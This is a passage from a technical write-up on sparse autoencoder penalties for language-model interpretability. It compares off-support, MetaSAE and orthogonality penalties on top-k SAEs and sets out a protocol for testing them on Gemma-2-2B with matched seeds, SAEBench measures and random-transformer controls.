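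Other comparisons suggest that JumpReLU does not simply reconstruct activations better. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had lower error than JumpReLU on the same layer of Gemma at budgets up to 64, and Levinson found the same on GPT-2 large in eight configurations. Neither comparison covers the high L0 values at which JumpReLU did better in probing. On GPT-2, JumpReLU also had fewer seed-dependent latents than top-k at similar explained variance.

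These results are a reason to try JumpReLU instead of top-k when L0 has to be high. They only indirectly support adding a penalty to top-k. An off-support penalty could train a top-k SAE's encoder to keep a latent's activation low on inputs where the latent isn't needed, but it wouldn't give the latent its own threshold.

### Rewording and the top-k cutoff

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examines whether a latent in a top-k SAE stays active when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. A latent just above the cutoff can become inactive because a previously discarded activation rises above it. If k = 2 and the second and third activations are 1.6 and 1.5, a rewording that lowers the second by 0.1 and raises the third by 0.1 reverses their order.

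The off-support penalty would lower the 1.5 activation on the original text, widening the gap. But if the training data also includes the reworded text and the order is reversed there, the penalty lowers the other latent on that text and could make the SAE more sensitive to wording. The penalty is more likely to help when the same latent ranks higher in most versions of the text, because it then mostly lowers the competing latent. The image trials cannot settle this because they did not test whether latents stay active across different versions of the same content.

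### Penalising directions that a second SAE can reconstruct

MetaSAEs build on a 2024 experiment by Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues, who trained a small SAE on the decoder directions of a larger one. This "meta SAE" reconstructed a latent for Einstein from directions for "scientist", "German" and "famous person". Levinson turns this kind of analysis into a training penalty. If dᵢ is a decoder direction and d̂ᵢ is the meta SAE's reconstruction of it, the main SAE's loss gains the term

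$$\lambda_2\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\frac{\|d_i - \hat{d}_i\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where n is the number of latents and σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. With σ² = 1, a direction that the meta SAE reconstructs with a squared error of 0.1 costs 0.90, and one with an error of 0.9 costs 0.41. Training alternates between ten steps that update the main SAE and five that update the meta SAE. In the first phase, the penalty pushes each direction away from its current reconstruction. In the second, the meta SAE learns to reconstruct the new directions.

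Levinson applied this to a BatchTopK SAE with 20,480 latents and k = 64 on layer 20 of GPT-2 large, using a meta SAE with 1,800 latents. The main measure was how often pairs of latents fire together beyond chance. For each pair, it is the correlation between the two latents' firing, and Levinson averaged its absolute value over all pairs. These are the changes relative to an ordinary SAE, for σ² = 1:

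| λ₂ | Co-occurrence | Reconstruction error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −3.8% | +3.5% |
| 0.3 | −7.5% | +9.3% |
| 1.0 | +2.8% | +19.6% |

In the table, the largest λ₂ increased co-occurrence, which contradicts Levinson's description of the effect as growing steadily with λ₂. Too strong a penalty probably forces apart directions that should be similar.

The 7.5% reduction may also overstate the penalty's effect. The ordinary SAE in this comparison had an average co-occurrence of 0.00227, which puts the penalised SAE at about 0.00210. Four other ordinary SAEs averaged about 0.00215 and differed from one another by only about 0.00001. Unless Levinson measured those four differently, the penalised SAE's average is only about 2% lower than theirs.

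Levinson checked interpretability with a variant of fuzzing. A judge model reads a latent's description and two text examples, one real and one in which random tokens replace the most strongly activating ones, and tries to pick the real one. A score of 0 means the judge is guessing, and 1 means it is always right. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as -1, the judge's accuracy rose from about 61.5% to 62.4%.

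The increase is statistically significant across 20,456 matched pairs of latents. However, the pairs come from one ordinary and one penalised SAE, so the test does not account for differences between training runs. Only 51.6% of the pairs had a higher score in the penalised SAE.

Levinson's examples show latents splitting by meaning. In the ordinary SAE, one latent fired on both senses of "too", as in "too hot" and "me too", while the penalised SAE had a separate latent for each. The split is easy to understand for someone reading the examples side by side, but the individual latents were no easier for the judge. The original latent had a fuzzing score of 0.727, and the two new ones scored 0.681 and 0.174. A narrower latent may still be more useful for steering if it avoids strengthening an unwanted sense of the word.

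Running GPT-2 large on the ordinary SAE's reconstructions raised its next-token loss by 2.5%, and using the penalised SAE's reconstructions raised it by 3.1%. The difference is only 0.6 percentage points, but it means the penalty increased the loss added by the SAE by about a quarter. A weaker setting (λ₂ = 0.1 and σ² = 3) raised reconstruction error by only 1.8% and reduced co-occurrence by 3.5%, so it seems the better starting point where accuracy matters.

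On layer 23 of Gemma 2 9B, the setting that worked best on GPT-2 large raised the fuzzing score by 8.6% in a sample of about 1,000 latents. No other setting tested on Gemma gave a clear gain. Levinson treats the result as tentative because the SAEs had not fully converged and the effects on co-occurrence were mixed. Gemma's own next-token loss was also oddly high, at 7.12 nats compared with 3.47 for GPT-2 large. Losses are hard to compare across tokenizers, but a gap this large in favour of the much weaker model suggests a fault in the evaluation.

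### Penalising overlap between directions

An orthogonality penalty pushes decoder directions towards right angles without training a second SAE. Miller and colleagues use the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2}{\|x\|_2} + \lambda \sum_{i<j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

In the earlier example with two features and k = 1, the squared overlap is 0 for separate latents and 0.5 for the mixed pair. This penalty can therefore favour separate latents, whereas the off-support and ratio penalties could be the same for both.

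The penalty still doesn't remove mixing completely. The reconstruction gain from a small tilt ε towards a missing feature is proportional to ε, as before, but the penalty grows only with ε², so a small enough tilt still lowers the total loss. In the two-feature example, if one latent stays on f0 and the formula uses squared error instead of normalised error, the best cosine between the two latents falls from 0.65 without a penalty to 0.25 with λ = 1 and 0.03 with λ = 10. These values are calculated from the formula, not measured in a trained SAE.

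The right penalty strength is harder to choose for language models, because an SAE has far more latents than the activations have dimensions, so its directions cannot all be perpendicular. With 65,536 latents in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine between directions cannot fall below about 0.02, which is close to the value for random directions. The model may also represent related concepts with similar directions, and the penalty would push those apart along with the mixtures.

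Miller and colleagues started from a published top-k SAE of this size, with k = 20, and inserted it after layer 13 of the model. They first fine-tuned the SAE on mathematical word problems with λ set to 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴. Then they froze the decoder and fine-tuned the language model around it. To save compute, they calculated the penalty at each step on a random sample of 1,024 latents, so any given pair of latents is sampled together only about once in 4,096 steps.

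To measure interpretability, they asked Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct which of five text snippets best fitted a latent's explanation. It chose correctly between 37% and 47% of the time, against 20% for guessing, and accuracy did not differ significantly between penalty strengths. They scored only 300 explanations, so two SAEs would need to differ by roughly eight percentage points for the difference to be reliable. The test therefore rules out a large effect but could have missed a small gain or loss.

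The penalty made interventions more successful. Miller and colleagues found 12 latents for male first names and swapped one for another while the model solved word problems, in 3,960 trials in total. The new name appeared in the answer 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest one. The model's accuracy on the problems did not change significantly.

Other measures of side effects were less consistent. With the strongest penalty, 77.3% of the original answer's tokens remained in the same order after the swap, compared with 76.3% without a penalty. With the two weaker penalties, only 74.6% and 73.0% did. A more orthogonal decoder therefore didn't always reduce unwanted changes, despite the benefit for names.

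Accuracy on word problems is also a poor measure of reconstruction here, because the language model trained with the SAE in place and could learn to work around information that the SAE loses. Someone who wants to interpret an existing model cannot train it this way without changing what they want to study.

OrtSAE, a related method that Korznikov and colleagues proposed in 2025, penalises high cosine similarity between latents within blocks of the decoder. Like Miller and colleagues' penalty, it treats every pair of latents the same way, whereas Levinson's penalty depends on whether a few shared directions can reconstruct a latent.

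### Ordering, agreement and leaky selection

Ordered SAEs, from December 2025, extend the Matryoshka design by giving the latents a fixed order, which addresses their arbitrary numbering. The method constrains neither weak activations nor the angles between directions, and a fixed order does not by itself stop a latent from combining several features.

Mutual feature regularisation (2024) trains several SAEs together and encourages them to learn similar latents. It aims to reduce differences between SAEs trained from different seeds, but SAEs that agree may still mix features.

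Leaky top-k multiplies activations outside the top k by a small number instead of zero, so they still contribute slightly to the reconstruction and receive a gradient from it. Researchers tried it on OthelloGPT, a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello rather than on text. The leak trains these activations to improve the reconstruction, while the off-support penalty trains them to be small, so success with one would not imply success with the other.

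### Activation penalties and decoder penalties

The MetaSAE and orthogonality penalties act only on the decoder directions, which get no gradient from the off-support and ratio penalties. The two kinds of penalty therefore leave different faults uncorrected.

A decoder penalty doesn't discourage false activations, so a latent can have a clean direction and still fire on the wrong inputs. Under an activation penalty, a latent whose direction mixes two features can still fire selectively on inputs that contain both. The gains from MetaSAEs are therefore weak evidence that the off-support penalty would help on a language model, and the unchanged explanation scores under the orthogonality penalty are weak evidence that it wouldn't.

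An orthogonality penalty directly lowers the similarity between decoder directions, so a low c_dec is no longer good evidence that the latents are free of mixing, because the optimiser may only have spread the directions apart. c_dec remains a more independent check for mixing with Jacquier and colleagues' penalties.

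## Testing a penalised top-k SAE on a language model

A trial of the off-support or ratio penalty on a language model has to distinguish better latents from the effects of a lower L0, a badly chosen k or a lucky training run. Each part of the protocol below has a published precedent or follows from a known weakness in the measures, but none of the trials described so far combines them all.

### Training matched pairs

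The test compares pairs of top-k SAEs trained with the same data, data order, k, width and random seed, one with the penalty and one with λ = 0. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) kept the data and its order identical across more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. If the seed is shared as well, both SAEs in a pair start from the same weights, which should reduce the noise in the difference between them.

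Both SAEs should run through the same code. Levinson trained a control that kept the second SAE but set its penalty weight to zero, and found no systematic change in co-occurrence, reconstruction error or fuzzing scores. The effects therefore came from the penalty, not the alternating training schedule.

Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is a convenient place to start because the sweeps over k already cover it. A much smaller model would be a poor choice. In the tests that use labelled concepts, Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M, probably because small models represent those concepts weakly.

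This is one possible plan for a single penalty:

| Stage | k | λ | Seeds | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose λ | 50, 200, 400 | Zero and four positive values | 1 | 15 |
| Compare | 50, 200, 400 | Zero and the chosen value | 6 new ones | 36 |
| Random-transformer control | 200 | Zero and the chosen value | 3 | 6 |

Chanin trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on this layer for 1.5 billion tokens, and each SAE took about 12 hours on one H100 GPU. At 500 million tokens, the length Karvonen and colleagues used, the 57 runs would take roughly 230 hours in total. The penalised runs would take somewhat longer.

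The analysis should treat each pair of SAEs as one observation, instead of each pair of latents, as Levinson did. With six pairs of SAEs, an average gain is statistically significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.05 times the standard deviation of the six differences. With three pairs, it has to exceed 2.5 times the standard deviation.

### Choosing λ and reporting the result

Choosing the best of several λ values produces an apparent gain even when the penalty does nothing. Chanin found that automated explanation scores for one Gemma SAE had a standard deviation of 0.004 when only the evaluation seed changed. With that much noise, the best of four equally good SAEs would score about 0.004 too high on average, and differences between training runs would increase that error.

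The remedy is to choose λ using one set of measures and judge it using others. Levinson chose the penalty weight by co-occurrence and reconstruction error, then checked it with fuzzing scores. For an activation penalty, a reasonable rule is to take the λ with the highest fuzzing score among those that keep explained variance within a preset limit. The image trials used a similar rule with an image-similarity score. λ has to be chosen separately for each k, and if the best value is the largest one tried, the range was too narrow.

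The comparison stage then uses new seeds and new documents. Its main results should be measures that were not used to choose λ, such as next-token loss, sparse probing, absorption and reappearance rates. A new fuzzing score is also worth reporting, but it is weaker evidence because a λ chosen for high fuzzing scores may suit that test in particular.

### Comparing at several k and at equal L0

Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing any new SAE method across L0 values from 20 to 200, with comparable baselines, because many measures vary strongly with sparsity. Varying k can also help show whether the penalty is needed. If the penalty helps at k = 50 but not at 200 or 400, it may only be making up for a budget that is too small, and raising k would be simpler. The plan goes up to 400 because the elbow near 200 came from BatchTopK SAEs, and plain top-k may need a larger budget.

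A penalty can also lower the realised L0. If a penalised SAE with k = 200 ends up with an L0 of 150, it should be compared with ordinary SAEs trained with k = 150 and k = 200. Karvonen and colleagues found that a lower L0 often gave better explanations, while a higher L0 gave better reconstruction, less absorption and higher scores on RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be edited without changing another. A penalty that only reduced L0 would therefore tend to improve explanations and worsen the other three measures.

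### What each measure can miss

Explained variance can rise because latents mix features, as in the 50-feature toy model of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. The total can also be high when reconstruction is poor outside a dominant direction, so the results should include both the total and the explained variance outside that direction.

**Next-token loss** is an average, so it may barely change even when predictions on a rare kind of text get much worse. It is usually converted to loss recovered, which makes small changes even harder to see. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.5 and zeroing the activation raises it to 12.5. If the penalty raises the loss on reconstructions from 2.6 to 2.7, loss recovered falls only from 99% to 98%, although the loss added by the SAE doubles from 0.1 to 0.2.

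**Automated explanation scores** have a high baseline. In SAEBench, a judge model is given 14 passages for each latent, of which four activate it and ten are random. A judge that rejected every passage would usually be right on ten of them, or 71%. Chanin scored a trained SAE at 0.790 and one with random weights and a matched L0 at 0.694, so a gain of 0.02 is about a fifth of the difference between them.

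The score is also averaged over a sample of live latents only. Suppose 900 latents score 0.85 and 100 score 0.70, for an average of 0.835. If the penalty kills the 100 weak latents, the average rises to 0.85 without any latent improving. Counting how many latents exceed a fixed score would show this.

Explanation scores don't depend on the decoder, which is a more serious gap for these penalties. Chanin shuffled a trained SAE's decoder so that each latent had the wrong direction. The explanation score stayed at 0.790 and the sae-probes score at 0.881, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, the same as with random weights. The off-support and ratio penalties act directly on the encoder, so they could improve explanation and probing scores without improving any decoder direction. The test should therefore include RAVEL, although SAEBench's version works only on Gemma-2-2B.

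The random SAE also scores high on **sparse probing**, reaching 0.745 on sae-probes. SAEBench's original version of the test averages each latent over all the tokens in a passage before fitting the classifier, so a latent that fires on the wrong words of a French sentence can still identify the sentence as French.

The number of **dead latents** depends on how much text the evaluation uses. A latent that fires on one token in ten million has an 82% chance of never appearing in a two-million-token sample, so both SAEs need to be evaluated on the same tokens. A histogram of firing rates is more informative than a single count. The count also doesn't measure whether the live latents are useful.

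**Realised L0** is also an average. An L0 of 90 could mean 90 active latents on every token, or 100 on four-fifths of tokens and 50 on the rest. In the second case, the penalty has reduced the number of active latents much more on some kinds of token than on others, and researchers should report which kinds.

### The absorption test

Absorption is especially important to measure because the off-support penalty lowers a general latent's activation wherever that latent narrowly misses the top k. A more specific latent may then represent the general feature instead.

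SAEBench tests this with the first letters of words. It trains a linear classifier for each letter on the model's own activations and treats the classifier's direction p as the true feature. Sparse probing then finds the main latents for that letter. For each word that the classifier gets right, the test measures how much of the letter direction comes from the main latents and how much from others. Latent i contributes its activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with p. When the main latents supply less than the model's full amount, the score is

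$$\text{absorption} = \frac{C_{other}}{C_{other} + C_{main}}$$

where C_main is the total contribution of the main latents and C_other is the total from other latents with positive contributions. For the word "snake", suppose the model's activation has a component of 10 along the direction for S. If the main S latent supplies 3 and a latent for snakes supplies 5, the absorption score is 5/8, or 0.625. If they supply 6 and 2, it is 0.25. The final score averages over all correctly classified words, including those with no absorption. Karvonen and colleagues plot one minus this value so that higher is better.

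With the default settings, every other latent with a positive contribution counts toward the score, however small that contribution is. Fifty latents that each supply 0.1 have the same effect on the score as one snake latent that supplies 5. A higher score could therefore come from many directions overlapping slightly with the letter direction rather than absorption by one specific latent. Listing the largest contributors for a sample of words would distinguish these cases.

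The absorption test covers only spelling, so it could miss absorption among topics or grammatical roles. Chanin's audit of SAEBench left this test out, so it is unknown how large a difference in scores must be to be reliable. Repeating the test on several ordinary SAEs would give an estimate.

### How far the measures agree

Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably do better on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed slightly worse than top-k and BatchTopK SAEs but did best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of L0. SAEs with an L1 penalty recovered the least next-token loss, but at an L0 above 200 they were the best at probing with a single latent.

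Agreement between measures is even weaker among similar SAEs. The rankings from different measures had an average correlation of 0.44 across Chanin's set of four very different SAEs, but only 0.08 across four variants of one design. One-latent and ten-latent versions of the same probing test had a correlation of −0.4. A top-k SAE with a light penalty probably belongs with the similar variants, so its measures may well disagree.

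If seven measures each have a 5% chance of a false difference and vary independently, at least one will show a false difference about 30% of the time. Experimenters should therefore name the main measures before training starts. Combining the measures into one score would not help, because the weights would be arbitrary.

Two SAEBench tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, are best left out. Both delete latents to see whether a concept disappears. Chanin found that, with 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. On synthetic data, spurious correlation removal at its standard setting ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones.

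### The random-transformer control

An explanation of a latent can be accurate even when the latent reflects nothing the language model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using top-k SAEs on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared trained models with untrained ones and with copies whose weights they replaced with random values of the same mean and variance.

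In many settings, especially with the larger models, fuzzing scores were similar for SAEs on trained and random models. When each token instead received fresh random noise as its input, scores fell almost to chance. A random transformer still receives consistent inputs for each token, and its layers can preserve the sparse structure of the text. A latent can therefore fire on one word, and be easy to explain, without any learned computation in the model. Heap and colleagues claim only that average explanation scores do not prove that SAEs learn more from trained models.

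Stability distinguishes a trained model from a randomly initialised one much better than detection scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents collapsed across a wide range of matching thresholds, but the SAEs could still get high detection scores. On the trained GPT-2, a large share of latents remained stable.

The control for the penalty trial is to train penalised and ordinary SAEs on normalised activations from a randomised copy of Gemma. If the penalty raises explanation scores by 0.02 on both the trained and randomised models, it may just favour latents with simple firing patterns. A gain on the trained model alone would be better evidence that the penalty helps recover learned structure. Next-token loss is no use here, because a random model predicts badly with or without an SAE.

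Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random models. If the penalty raises explanation scores but lowers entropy on the trained model, it has probably tied latents more closely to particular words, which can make them easier to describe without making them more useful.

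### How many seeds to train

The stability test compares SAEs of the same type, penalised or ordinary, trained with different seeds. Six seeds give each latent five chances to reappear, which is too few to label individual latents as stable or unstable.

A latent whose true reappearance rate is 0.5 has a (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%, chance of being absent from all five comparison runs, and the same chance of appearing in all five. Among 1,000 such latents, about 31 would look completely unstable and another 31 perfectly stable.

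The 5% cutoff for unstable latents also needs more runs. With N comparisons, the smallest possible non-zero rate is 1/N. With five comparisons that is 20%, so a latent meets the "at most 5%" cutoff only if it is never seen again. Observing a non-zero rate of 5% or less takes at least 20 comparisons, or 21 SAEs including the anchor.

With 20 comparisons, the cutoff is usable but not precise. A latent with a true reappearance rate of 20% still has a 7% chance of reappearing at most once and being labelled unstable. If a latent never reappears, it takes 59 comparisons to rule out a true rate above 5% with 95% confidence. Gerasimov and colleagues used 95 comparisons.

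Training 21 penalised and 21 ordinary SAEs at one value of k would take about 170 GPU-hours, so these runs are worth adding only after the six-seed comparison shows a promising difference. The penalised and ordinary SAEs need to have the same L0 here too, because a smaller k alone can make latents more stable.

### Reading the results

The most likely explanation depends on which measures change together. All the outcomes below compare penalised SAEs with ordinary ones.

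| Outcome | Likely reading | Next check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better explanations and RAVEL scores, with next-token loss, absorption and L0 unchanged at several k | The penalty probably improved the latents | Random-transformer control, then another layer or model |
| Better explanations, worse next-token loss | The latents are simpler but omit information the model uses | An ordinary SAE with a smaller k and the same loss |
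| Better explanations, lower realised L0 | The penalty may act like a smaller budget | An ordinary SAE with k set to that L0 |
| Better stability, lower realised L0 | A smaller budget alone could explain the gain | The same matched-L0 SAE, retrained with several seeds |
| Better explanations, more absorption | General latents may have stopped firing on special cases | How often latents fire when their concept is present |
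| Better explanations and probing, unchanged RAVEL scores | The encoder is more selective, but the directions may be no better | Steering with matched latents from both SAEs |
| Gains only at the smallest k | The penalty is partly making up for a bad budget | An ordinary SAE with a larger k |
| Higher explained variance, no other gain | More feature mixing, or an undertrained ordinary SAE | Decoder similarity and longer training |
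| Better stability, worse probing | The same mixtures may recur in every run, or useful rare latents may be gone | Synthetic data with correlated features |
| Equal gains on trained and random models | The penalty favours simple patterns in the text | Token entropy of the latents |
| No reliable difference | The effect is absent or too small for the test | The smallest gain the six pairs could have detected |
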